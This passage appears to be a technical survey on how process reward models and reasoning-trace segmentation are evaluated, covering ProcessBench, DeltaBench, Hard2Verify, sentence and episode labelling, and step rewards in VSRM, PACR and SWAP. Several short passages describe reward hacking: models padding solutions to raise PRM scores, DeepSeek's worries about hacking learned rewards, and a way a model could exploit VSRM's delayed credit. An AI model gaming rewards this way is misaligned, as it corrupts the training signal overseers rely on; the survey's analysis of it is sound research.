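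*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) treats every step after the first error labeled in ProcessBench as wrong, but acknowledges that this may not match real reasoning. By that rule, 14 of the 16 lines in the 20! solution are wrong. Only three are wrong if a line must contain a mistake or build on one to count as wrong, and only one is wrong if correct work from a wrong intermediate result gets credit, as it often does in school exams. The first error is in line 3 under all three rules.

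This agreement works less well for long traces, because a reasoning model may notice a mistake and fix it. Suppose a model makes a mistake at step 4, corrects it at step 9, and makes another at step 30 that ruins the answer. The first-error label is 4, which doesn't explain why the answer is wrong. Without the second mistake, the label would still be 4, even though the final argument would be sound. For solutions with correct answers, *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) instead uses a model to find each passage of reflection and trace it back to the earliest step containing the error that the passage mentions.

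### DeltaBench's sections

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, built DeltaBench from such traces and asked verifiers to find every error. Its 1,236 traces average 4,418 tokens and cover mathematics (562), programming (373), physics, chemistry and biology (154), and general reasoning (147). The reasoning models QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking generated them.

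He and colleagues considered blank-line steps too numerous to annotate by hand, and many of them too small to matter. They split each trace at blank lines, then had GPT-4 group consecutive steps into sections, each an independent subtask. GPT-4 names only the first and last step of each section, which gives it less opportunity to alter the text than rewriting the whole solution would. Traces average 16 sections of about 280 tokens each.

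Annotators with master's degrees or doctorates answered four questions about each section:

- Does it introduce a new strategy?
- Is it useful for reaching the right answer?
- Does it contain an error and, if so, at which step does the error first appear, and what is the correction?
- Does it reflect on earlier work and, if so, is the reflection right?

They judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and about 68% of the reflections useless. These percentages may not be typical of the three models, because He and colleagues used automatic checks to select traces that probably contained errors.

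The best verifier on DeltaBench was GPT-4-turbo, prompted to list the faulty sections, with an F1 of 40.8. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 29.2. These scores aren't comparable with ProcessBench's, because DeltaBench uses the ordinary F1, averaged over traces. The ordinary F1 combines precision, the share of flagged sections that are faulty, with recall, the share of faulty sections that are flagged. GPT-4-turbo had a recall of 57% and a precision of 37%, so most of the sections it flagged were sound.

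The two benchmarks also rank verifiers differently. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini led ProcessBench with 87.9 to GPT-4o's 61.9, but on DeltaBench it scored 19.9 to GPT-4o's 30.9. Language models prompted as judges did much worse on traces of 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than on shorter ones. PRMs, which score one section at a time, varied less with length but did worse overall.

### Olympiad proofs by stronger models

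*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the test to harder problems and stronger solvers. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiads. Most of the problems are open-ended, with no short final answer for a verifier to recognise. The dataset has 200 solutions with 1,860 labelled steps, and took over 500 hours of human work, or about 16 minutes a step.

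The models were asked to write exam-style proofs in steps, and solutions that consisted of a few long, dense steps were removed. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, derives from one, or relies on a result without justifying it.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B had the best PRM score on ProcessBench, 78.3, but fell to 37.3 on the same first-error task. GPT-5 scored 69.7. Weaker verifiers accepted almost every step. In one case, a solver stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input, and an open model with 36 billion parameters accepted the argument.

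Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as well below random guessing, which they put at an F1 of 50. That baseline is right for a yes-or-no question about one step but much too high for locating an error, because a guesser who suspects an error must still pick one step out of about nine. Answering "no error" half the time and otherwise picking a step at random would score about 10.

### The same verifier, cut differently

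Splitting a solution into fewer steps makes the first error easier to guess by chance. A random guess is right 1 time in 15 when the solution has 15 steps, and 1 time in 5 when the same text is split into five. A guesser who says "no error" half the time and otherwise picks a step at random gets an F1 of 6.2 with 15 steps and 16.7 with five. A guesser who never reads the solution can do better by learning where errors tend to fall. In ProcessBench they cluster in the early steps, and *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers models that use tools, found a significant portion of first errors at step 1 in two of its datasets.

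Coarser steps also make some near misses count as correct. Suppose a verifier always picks the line just before the error in a 15-line solution, so its accuracy is 0%. If the lines are grouped in threes and the verifier picks the block containing its chosen line, it is wrong only when the error is the first line of a block (line 4, 7, 10 or 13). If the error is equally likely to be at any line from 2 to 15, accuracy on faulty solutions rises to 71% (10 of 14), although the verifier still chooses the same lines.

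Then there are sound steps, each of which is another chance for a false alarm. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write the probability that a PRM puts the first error at step j as

p(j) = r₁ · r₂ · … · rⱼ₋₁ · (1 − rⱼ),

where each r is the probability that the step is correct. To find a late error, the PRM must first accept everything before it. If a PRM accepts a sound step 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it accepts a sound 15-step solution 74% of the time and a sound five-step one 90% of the time. The advantage is smaller in practice if long steps are harder to judge.

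An error can also span a step boundary. The solution of x² + x = 0 in the PRM800K instructions sets x = 0 aside and never returns to it. ProcessBench counts a missing condition as an error, so one annotator could mark the line that sets x = 0 aside and another the line that gives the answer. If both lines are in one step, the annotators mark the same step.

Training also fits a verifier to steps of a particular size. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, where a step is often a line with one algebraic move, and tested it on ProcessBench, where a step is a paragraph with several. It still beat every other PRM in their comparison, so the mismatch doesn't make a PRM unusable, but the comparison doesn't show how much the mismatch hurt its performance. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns of the opposite mismatch, in which a PRM penalises a valid partial step because the text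 was split at an awkward point in the sentence.

Even a verifier that doesn't work in steps must use the benchmark's steps when tested on it. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a model that scores every token. For ProcessBench, it subtracts the score at the end of one step from the score at the end of the next, and judges whether the later step is correct by comparing the difference with a threshold tuned on GSM8K. The score can change more over a longer step, so the best threshold presumably depends on how the solution is divided.

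### What the experiments have tested

No published experiment appears to have re-divided ProcessBench or DeltaBench and run the same verifier on both versions. DeltaBench would suit such an experiment well because its annotators recorded the step within a section where an error first appears, so the same traces could be scored by section and by blank-line step. A fair comparison would also report a random guesser's score for each division.

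The closest experiment on training is in StepWiser, which compares chunks with pieces split at blank lines. Only the judges that wrote out an analysis did better with chunks, possibly because chunks are more like ProcessBench's steps than blank-line pieces are.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) comes closest to changing the division into steps at test time. It rewrites the proofs in Hard2Verify into modules, checks each module, and maps the verdicts back to the benchmark's own steps. It matched its baseline in the share of proofs in which it caught every marked error. The rewriting changes the words as well as the boundaries, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the boundaries.

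Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, changed the number of steps by inserting redundant ones, such as restatements, into 4,687 solutions. For a PRM that averages its step scores, adding m steps to a solution of k steps changes the overall score by

m / (k + m) · (average score of the added steps − average score of the original steps).

Adding four restatements that each score 0.95 to eight steps that average 0.70 raises the average to 0.78. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's score rose by more than a tenth on 47.6% of the solutions. For Math-Shepherd, the correlation between a solution's score and its correctness fell from 0.38 to about 0.25. Shihab and colleagues added text to solutions and scored each solution as a whole, so their result is only indirect evidence about locating the first error. It does show that PRM scores change with the number of steps when the reasoning is otherwise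 the same.

*PRMBench* (2025), which tests verifiers on solutions with planted errors, found that PRMs did better on errors at later steps, while proprietary language models did about equally well at all steps. Merging lines lowers the step number of every error that comes after them. That could hurt a PRM if the pattern comes from the number of steps before the error, but not if it comes from the amount of text. *PRMBench* varied the two together, so its results don't show which.

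Pandit and colleagues kept the steps fixed and asked language models to find the first wrong one in two ways. The models either named it directly or labelled every step, in which case the first step labelled wrong counted as the answer. Labelling every step raised GPT-5's score from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered the 36-billion-parameter model's from 45.2 to 33.6. Since changing the question can move a score by ten points in either direction, changing the steps could plausibly do the same.

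### Judges that read the whole solution

On all three benchmarks, the best general language model prompted to read a finished solution and point to its errors beat the best PRM.

| Benchmark | Best PRM, F1 | Best language-model judge, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, 78.3 | o1-mini, 87.9 |
| DeltaBench | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 29.2 | GPT-4-turbo, 40.8 |
| Hard2Verify | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, 37.3 | GPT-5, 69.7 |

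Much of the lead comes from the strength of the judge model. Prompted the same way on ProcessBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 5.1, far below any PRM. The judges in the table are also old. The o1-mini result dates from 2024, and the strongest models available in October 2026 would probably score higher.

The highest ProcessBench score among verifiers published in 2026 appears to be 75.8, from the 14-billion-parameter PRM in *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). In their abstract, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues claim a gain of 5.4 points over strong baselines, but the lead over GenPRM, a 2025 PRM half the size, is 1.5 points. When GPRM judges a step, it reads the text before that step, its own verdicts on the earlier steps, and the text of all the later ones, so it falls between a PRM and a judge of whole solutions.

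Zhang and colleagues report that without the later steps, the verifier picked the right step in 49.2% of cases, picked the wrong one in 37.6%, and missed the error in 13.2%. With the later steps, it picked the wrong one in only 15.7%. They attribute most of the improvement to exploratory steps that look like mistakes until the solution uses them. When a verifier guides a solution as the model writes it, the model has to generate more text, because it must finish each candidate before GPRM can judge its next step.

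A verifier that finds errors better doesn't always choose solutions better. On ProcessBench, the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 and Math-Shepherd's scored 31.5. Gadetsky and colleagues used both to choose among eight solutions to each problem from three mathematics benchmarks, and each picked a right answer 60.4% of the time on average. At least one of the eight solutions was right for 69.1% of the problems, so a better verifier could have scored higher.

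## Splitting the long traces of reasoning models

Most rules for dividing text into steps suit short solutions that go straight to an answer. In the long traces of reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, the resulting pieces of text often don't contain a complete step of reasoning. DeltaBench therefore groups the pieces into sections before labelling.

### One short trace in 13 pieces

The constructed trace below, for the 20! problem, imitates the style of a reasoning model, with a blank line after every piece.

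1. We need the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000.
2. Let me factor 200,000 first.
3. 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴.
4. Now 20!. The power of 5 is 4, since 5, 10, 15 and 20 each give one.
5. Alternatively, I could list the divisors of 200,000 and test them.
6. Hmm, there are a lot of those.
7. OK, the power of 2 in 20! is 10 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 18.
8. So the greatest common factor is 2⁹·5⁴ = 320,000.
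9. Wait, check that.
10. That's bigger than 200,000.
11. So the factorisation was wrong.
12. 200,000 = 2·10⁵ = 2⁶·5⁵.
13. So it's 2⁶·5⁴ = 40,000.

The answer is right. The trace has only about 200 tokens, but splitting it at blank lines gives 13 pieces, and several are hard to label. "Wait, check that" is an instruction, so it can't be true or false. "Alternatively, I could list the divisors" suggests a method that would work, but the model doesn't use it. A labeller could mark both as neutral, but a verifier learns little from that label.

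The work on 20! starts in piece 4 and resumes in piece 7, after the model considers and drops another method. Cutting the trace cannot join those two pieces without including the text between them.

In piece 11, the model withdraws piece 3. Labelling that stops at the first error would miss this withdrawal, and rollouts might mark piece 3 as sound. Later work has also labelled the steps after an error, or judged each reflection separately.

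Real traces are much longer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 traces that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote on hard MATH problems. These averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Traces on easier questions also have many parts. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) annotated 38 of DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from the SAT, an American college admission test. The answers averaged about 24 paragraphs and 81 sentences.

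*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collected 410,991 sentences from 15 models' answers to 100 olympiad-level problems. The seven open reasoning models wrote about 88% of the tokens, so their traces probably averaged around 500 sentences. A person rating each sentence in 40 seconds, the pace of the 20! record in PRM800K, would need about five and a half hours to label one such trace.

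### Sentences, and what each one does to the answer

Bogdan and colleagues chose the sentence as their unit because it is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps. They did not ask whether a sentence is correct. They measured how much it changes the answer that the model goes on to give:

1. From the point just before the sentence, the model writes 100 continuations, each with a new sentence in that place.
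2. From the point just after the original sentence, it writes another 100.
3. A program discards the continuations from step 1 whose new sentence means much the same as the original, since these show nothing about what happens without it.
4. The program compares the final answers in the two sets.

For the comparison they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

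importance = p₁ ln(p₁/q₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/q₂) + …

Each p is the share of continuations that end in a particular answer without the sentence, and each q is the share with it. Suppose the model always ends on 40,000 or 320,000. If 40% of continuations reach 40,000 without the sentence and 80% reach it with the sentence, the importance is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) = 0.38. If the sentence instead lowered the share from 80% to 40%, the importance would be 0.33. The measure is high both for a sentence that makes the correct answer much more likely and for one that makes it much less likely, so a verifier would also need the direction of the change.

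GPT-4o then labelled each sentence by its function.

| Category | What the sentence does | Share of sentences, % |
|---|---|---|
| Active computation | Algebra and calculation | 32.7 |
| Fact retrieval | Recalls a formula or a detail of the problem | 20.1 |
| Plan generation | States or chooses what to do next | 15.5 |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates or backtracks | 14.0 |
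| Problem setup | Restates the problem | 2.4 |
| Final answer | Gives the answer | 0.7 |
| Result consolidation and self-checking | Sums up results, or checks earlier work | The remaining 15 or so |

Plans and expressions of doubt make up nearly three in ten sentences, and these two categories had more effect on the answer than computation or fact retrieval. Many of these sentences are also among the hardest to call true or false.

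This is partly because a plan largely determines the calculations after it. In one of their traces, the model works out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five base-16 digits of four bits each make 20 bits. At sentence 13 it starts converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations with the right answer jumps. It reaches 19 bits by sentence 41, notices the conflict with its earlier answer, and rechecks both conversions. At sentence 66, more than 50 sentences after the claim of 20 bits, it explains that leading zeros don't count.

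Bogdan and colleagues also tried a simpler test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that test, computation sentences mattered most. It did not detect the turn at sentence 13, because the conversion had not yet produced a number. This difference matters for reinforcement learning because several methods there use a version of the simpler test.

The full method takes far too much compute to label training data. Sampling 100 continuations at each of 144 sentences takes 14,400 continuations per trace, or about 30 million tokens if each is as long as the text it replaces. The estimates are still noisy, because the difference between two sets of 100 has a standard error of 7 percentage points when the success rate is near 50%, and discarding similar sentences makes the first set smaller. The findings also come from ten problems that the model solved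 between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence has the most room to change the outcome.

Another problem with treating the sentence as a self-contained unit is that its content often reappears later in the trace after an experimenter removes it, as *Thought Branches* (2025) reports. The paper therefore counts how many interventions it takes to keep an idea out, which it calls resilience, and measures the effect on the answer when the idea is absent from the whole trace. In the 20! trace, removing "That's bigger than 200,000" might change little if the model would notice the size of 320,000 two sentences later anyway.

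Bogdan and colleagues found one possible way to group sentences. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text it draws on, concentrate on a few sentences. In the binary-digits trace, these sentences tended to start a calculation or state a key conclusion, and they divided the trace into pieces such as "convert to decimal" and "check the conversion". The method is promising, but this grouping comes from one worked example, and the researchers caution that a sentence's position in the trace confounds their attention results.

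### Episodes from the study of human problem solving

In the 1980s, the mathematics-education researcher Alan Schoenfeld analysed recordings of people thinking aloud as they solved unfamiliar problems. He described their work as a sequence of episodes: reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. He later added monitoring, which covers remarks on one's own progress. Li, Zhang and colleagues labelled DeepSeek-R1's sentences with these seven categories, and Li, Fan and colleagues added an eighth for giving the answer.

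The examples in the table apply their definitions to the constructed trace. The last two columns show how two models divided their tokens between the episodes on the olympiad-level problems.

| Episode | Example | DeepSeek-R1, % of tokens | GPT-4o, % of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | "We need the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000" | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Analyse | "The power of 5 is 4, since 5, 10, 15 and 20 each give one" | 30.8 | 22.7 |
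| Plan | "Let me factor 200,000 first" | 5.7 | 13.0 |
| Implement | "200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴" | 36.4 | 40.8 |
| Explore | "Alternatively, I could list the divisors" | 9.2 | 2.6 |
| Verify | "That's bigger than 200,000" | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| Monitor | "Wait, check that" | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Answer | "So it's 2⁶·5⁴ = 40,000" | 2.9 | 6.9 |

DeepSeek-R1 used two thirds of its tokens for analysis and implementation, where most of the checkable claims are. Many sentences have no truth value, but most of these are short, so they cause more trouble when each sentence gets one label than their share of the text suggests.

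Episodes are hard to label because one can occur inside another. While checking an answer, a model may plan the check, calculate and then judge the result. Li, Zhang and colleagues call this "Plan during Verify". They used two layers of labels, first marking each paragraph as general work, exploration or verification, and then labelling its sentences. A division into consecutive steps has only one layer. Li, Fan and colleagues dropped the paragraph labels to simplify annotation at scale.

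How well people agree on these labels is unclear. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained three annotators until their agreement reached "a certain level", but their account of the procedure doesn't give the figure. The available evidence compares language models with the human labels:

- GPT-4.1, with the annotation guidebook and examples, matched 80.5% of the human labels (κ = 0.76) on a test set of 30% of the SAT data.
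- GPT-5 matched 86.3% (κ = 0.83) of 7,067 human-labelled sentences from the olympiad problems. It also saw the earlier sentences and their labels, and wrote a justification for each choice.

The first figure may be too high. GPT-4.1 matched only 68.1% of the sentence labels in the whole SAT corpus, apparently with the same prompt. For both figures to be right, it would have to score about 63% on the other 70% of the data, and Li, Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap. GPT-4.1 most often mislabelled analysis or implementation as verification, as one would expect if the calculations inside a check fit more than one label.

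Episode labels can't locate an error because they describe only what a sentence is for. For example, the false equality 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ and the correct one that replaces it are both labeled "implement". The labels could be used to select the sentences that contain a claim worth judging, though none of these papers appears to have trained a verifier that way.

Li, Fan and colleagues looked for links between episodes and right answers. They fitted a regression to 500 traces from five reasoning models, using the share of each episode and how often each transition between episodes occurred. A large share of exploration was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer (coefficient −0.54). Moving from exploration to monitoring was the strongest predictor of a right one (+0.41), while moving directly from exploration to verification predicted a wrong one (−0.45). They conclude that in good solutions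 the model pauses to assess its progress after exploring. However, the regression doesn't include problem difficulty. Harder problems probably lead to both more exploration and more wrong answers, so some of these coefficients may reflect difficulty.

Episodes are also useful for describing how traces change when training shortens them. L1, which trains a model to stay within a length limit, cut one small model's traces from 9,897 tokens to 2,437. The share spent on verification fell from 11.4% to 7.0%, and the share spent on analysis fell from 26.9% to 18.3%. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) trained a classifier on the labels from Li, Fan and colleagues and used it to check a different shortening method. The classifier reads only the current sentence and the one before it, which avoids calling a large model for each sentence. Under this method, the episode shares barely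 changed as the traces got shorter.

### Thoughts, and the words that end them

A thought is a larger unit than a sentence. *SmartSwitch* (2025) defines it as an independent unit of reasoning aimed at a sub-problem or an intermediate goal, and a new one begins when the model changes its approach. Researchers find these changes by looking for words that models tend to use when they switch. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to scan each response for expressions such as "alternatively". One answer from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, contained 25 thoughts.

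The models switched more often on harder problems, and more often in wrong answers than in right ones on every test set. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* interprets this as underthinking, in which a model abandons promising approaches before working them out. *SmartSwitch* found the same pattern on MATH problems. As with exploration, problem difficulty could explain part of the pattern. But the interpretation is plausible, because a model that gives up on the right approach will probably get the answer wrong.

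Splitting a trace into thoughts suits the way reasoning models write better than splitting it at blank lines, but transition words are an imperfect guide to where thoughts begin. In the constructed trace, "Alternatively" correctly marks a switch to listing divisors. The model then returns to its first approach with "OK". A search for "alternatively" and similar words would miss this return and group the rest of the solution with the abandoned idea of listing divisors. A better detector would find the return, but it would still divide the first approach into two thoughts.

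A thought can also be too large a unit for locating an error. If "OK" marked a boundary, the piece after it would contain a correct calculation, a wrong answer, the discovery of the mistake and the right answer.

### Three rules from reinforcement learning

Researchers who reward parts of a trace during reinforcement learning need boundaries in every solution the model writes, so they favour rules that a program can apply quickly. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (Yue, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents VSRM, which aims to shorten traces without losing accuracy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* presents SWAP, which has the same aim. *PACR* uses extra rewards to speed up learning. All three methods measure how close the model is to the right answer at every boundary and reward progress, without training a PRM.

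| Method | Where it cuts | Guard against tiny pieces | What it measures at each boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSRM | Before a sentence with a word such as "so", "but" or "wait" | Skips the first 200 tokens; cuts at least 100 tokens apart | How many of five immediate answers are right |
| PACR | At a line break, or a full stop and a space | Merges fragments under five tokens with the piece before | The probability of the right answer |
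| SWAP | At the next line break after about 350 tokens | At most 25 pieces | The probability of the right answer |

Yue and colleagues did not use a second model to find the steps because it would add its own uncertainty. They had noticed that words such as "however", "thus" and "wait" tend to appear where a model finishes one step and starts another. The distance rule prevents multiple cuts in a sentence with several such words, and cutting at the start of the sentence keeps each piece readable. The method gives 10 to 20 pieces per trace. The constructed trace is so short that it falls almost entirely within the 200 tokens that VSRM skips.

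At each cut, VSRM closes the reasoning and has the model write five answers of up to 768 tokens. The reward for a piece is the change in the share of right answers. Most pieces don't change this share, so a piece also gets credit for a change up to four pieces later, multiplied by 0.7 for each piece of distance. If the share at successive cuts is 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the piece that raises it to 0.8 gets 0.6, the piece before it gets 0.42 and the one before that gets 0.29. A piece that consists mostly of doubt can therefore be rewarded for the correction it leads to, without anyone having to decide whether the doubt was true.

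A model could exploit this credit by delaying a good step, since four idle pieces before the jump would together earn about 1.06, more than the jump itself. The model doesn't seem to have learned to do this in training. On MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces fell from 4,960 tokens to 2,400 with the delayed credit and to 2,990 without it. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 82.2% compared with 82.4% before training. On the 2024 AIME, the length fell from 12,605 to 7,065 tokens and accuracy went from 28.8% to 29.2%.

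*PACR* justifies its rule as simple and usable with any model, and the merging keeps the pieces from getting too small. A bare "Wait." joins the sentence it casts doubt on, but "Wait, check that." has about five tokens, so it probably stays a separate step.

In the better of PACR's two versions, a step's reward is its own gain in the log-probability of the right answer plus the discounted sum of all later gains. Without the discount, this reward would equal the final log-probability minus the log-probability before the step, however finely the text in between was cut. Step boundaries still matter when PACR scales the rewards, because it compares the k-th step of each solution with the k-th step of the others in its group. On long traces, it may end up comparing a calculation at the twentieth step of one solution with a hesitation at the twentieth step of another.

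Averaged over five benchmarks and three training runs, this version beat training on outcomes alone by 2.5 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Much of that gain comes from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and without them the averages fall to 0.6 and 0.4 points. The rule also hasn't really been tested on long traces, because these two models aren't reasoning models and a third, Qwen3-4B, ran with its thinking mode off.

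SWAP splits a trace by token count. Its researchers prefer this to splitting at sentence ends or transition words because it is simpler and more robust, and because it limits the number of pieces. SWAP allows at most 25 pieces, so on a trace of 12,000 tokens, the longest allowed in training, each piece grows to about 480 tokens. It rewards a piece only if the right answer becomes more probable than at any earlier boundary, the same rule that marginal information gain uses. When a correct solution is longer than is typical for that problem's correct solutions, SWAP divides a length penalty among the pieces, with most of it going to those that contributed least.

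Across five benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces became 64.3% shorter, and its accuracy rose from 47.7% to 53.4%. Spreading the penalty evenly over the pieces gave the same accuracy but longer traces, averaging 4,676 tokens instead of 3,486. Measuring each piece's contribution therefore helped shorten the traces, even though the pieces were split without regard to meaning.

All three methods judge progress by what the model would answer if it stopped at the boundary, which is close to the simple test that missed sentence 13 in the binary-digits trace. They compensate by passing credit backwards. VSRM does this over four pieces, while PACR and SWAP add later rewards to earlier text. Crude boundaries may work for these methods because a plan still gets some of the credit when the calculation that follows it falls into a different piece.

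### Whether the choice of rule mattered

Of the three papers, only the SWAP paper appears to vary how traces are split, by changing the size of the pieces. With pieces of 150 tokens instead of 350, accuracy on MATH problems fell from 86.5% to 83.6% and the average trace shrank from 1,597 to 1,353 tokens. With pieces of 650 tokens instead of 350, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 33.9% to 29.0% and the average trace grew from 4,915 to 7,658 tokens. The paper explains that small pieces lead to too many penalties for text with little gain, while large ones make the measurement less precise.

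These differences are large enough to take seriously, but piece size may not be their direct cause. SWAP gives each token the sum of the rewards for its own piece and all later ones, so having more pieces tends to increase that sum and strengthen the step signal relative to the outcome reward. When a separate experiment in the same paper strengthened the step signal directly, traces became shorter and, past a certain point, less accurate, as they did with 150-token pieces. Adjusting the signal strength for each size would show whether small pieces are worse in themselves. If the limit of 25 pieces stayed in place, the 150-token and 350-token settings would also have cut any trace longer than 8,750 tokens in the same way.

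Yue and colleagues' ablations test the delayed credit and an added length penalty, but keep the transition words unchanged. The main ablation in *PACR* compares two ways of scaling the rewards. VSRM, which splits traces at transition words, and SWAP, which splits them by token budget, trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on data from the same source. On MATH problems, SWAP produced shorter traces and a larger gain in accuracy. These differences can't be attributed to the step boundaries, because SWAP penalises length explicitly and VSRM doesn't, and they use different training algorithms and measures of progress.

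Yang and colleagues have come closest to a direct comparison on long traces, by testing splits at reflection words against splits at blank lines, but their test was unlikely to detect a difference.

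## DeepSeek-R1's decision against process reward models

VSRM, PACR and SWAP all reward the parts of a trace that bring the model closer to the right answer. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, by rewarding only the answer. It had tried PRMs and abandoned them, and the first reason it gave was that a step is hard to define. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the project, and *Nature* published a version in September 2025 under the title *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues).

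### What DeepSeek did instead

DeepSeek first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Half of the reward was for a correct answer, which a program checked against the known result or a set of test cases. The other half was for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The reward therefore depended on only one boundary in the text, the one between the reasoning and the answer.

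Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, so the model wrote about 5.3 million solutions. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A strong base model can evidently learn long, self-correcting reasoning without step rewards, though the result doesn't show whether step rewards would have sped up the learning.

### Three objections, one about steps

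In a passage on unsuccessful attempts, *DeepSeek-R1* calls PRMs a reasonable method and lists three limitations that "may hinder" their success:

- **Defining a step.** It is "challenging to explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning".
- **Judging a step.** It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps.
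- **Reward hacking.** A model-based PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", which means that the model in training raises its score without reasoning any better. Retraining the PRM to keep up takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

The conclusion is milder than the list. DeepSeek-R1 says that PRMs are good at ranking finished responses and guiding search, but that their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the computation they added. It also cautions that DeepSeek's failures with PRMs don't mean PRMs can't produce effective reasoning models. The passage gives no accuracy figures and doesn't say how DeepSeek divided the traces or labelled the steps, so readers can't tell whether a different segmentation would have worked better.

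Only the first objection concerns segmentation. Even with perfect boundaries for every trace, the steps would be hard to judge and the model could learn to exploit the PRM.

The first objection probably wasn't decisive either. Elsewhere, the paper says DeepSeek used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because of reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. An outcome-based model scores the whole solution and needs no step boundaries, yet DeepSeek rejected it for the same reasons.

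DeepSeek also tried and failed to make Monte Carlo tree search work. This method explores many partial solutions and uses a value model to decide which to continue. It needed solutions divided into steps, so DeepSeek prompted the model to mark the steps with tags. The paper attributes the failure to the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of training a fine-grained value model, and doesn't mention the tags as a problem.

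### How well each objection holds up

A trace that DeepSeek printed shows why steps are hard to define. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. DeepSeek-R1-Zero squares both sides twice and correctly reaches

x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0.

Later the model writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts the same derivation again. The interruption could be its own step, the end of the first derivation, or the beginning of the second. It is neither true nor false, and the algebra after it correctly repeats earlier work. Even if each derivation were a single step, a labeller would still have to decide how much credit the repetition deserves.

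The objection about judging steps is well supported. Rollout labels often disagree with human ones, and human labelling gets much slower as the problems get harder. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* calls this a limit on "cognitive scalability". It argues that once models reason better than their annotators, a PRM trained on human labels will penalise valid steps that the annotators couldn't follow. The survey proposes that people supervise automatic checkers instead, but attempts to translate ordinary reasoning into Lean showed that these checkers cover only part of it.

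DeepSeek had direct experience with reward hacking. It used learned reward models for general requests, which have no answer key, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates of its final reinforcement learning stage, because training with them for longer could lead to hacking. Other groups have seen models pad their solutions to raise their PRM scores.

"Inevitably" is still too strong, because reward hacking depends on how long a model trains against a reward and on whether the reward is tied to a known answer. DeepSeek itself found that fixed rules resisted hacking, as did a language model that compares the final answer with a reference. VSRM and PACR also measure progress towards a reference answer, so there is no separate PRM for the model to exploit.

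*A Survey of Process Reward Models* agrees that PRMs are easier to exploit than ORMs, but it credits ORMs with "ground-truth verification", which describes an answer key better than a learned model. The survey also concludes that step-level signals are noisier, because it finds that in PRM800K the standard deviation of length is 71.7 tokens for steps and 50.6 for whole solutions. This is weak evidence, since variation in length isn't noise in the scores. A solution's length is also the sum of its steps' lengths, so it should normally vary more than the length of a single step, and the survey doesn't explain why it found the opposite.

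### Exact steps that didn't help

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* separates the objections to process reward models better than DeepSeek's account does, because some of its steps were almost perfectly defined. One of its two datasets consists of problems about restaurant prices, in which the model has to follow a chain of 5 to 14 equations to find the price of one dish. A typical clue is that two tuna poke bowls cost 18 dollars more than a spaghetti carbonara. In half of the problems, the researchers removed an equation from the chain, so the right answer is "Unknown".

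The prompt required the model to put each step inside tags, derive exactly one new price per step, and state the dish and its price. Each step therefore had an exact boundary and one claim that a program could check.

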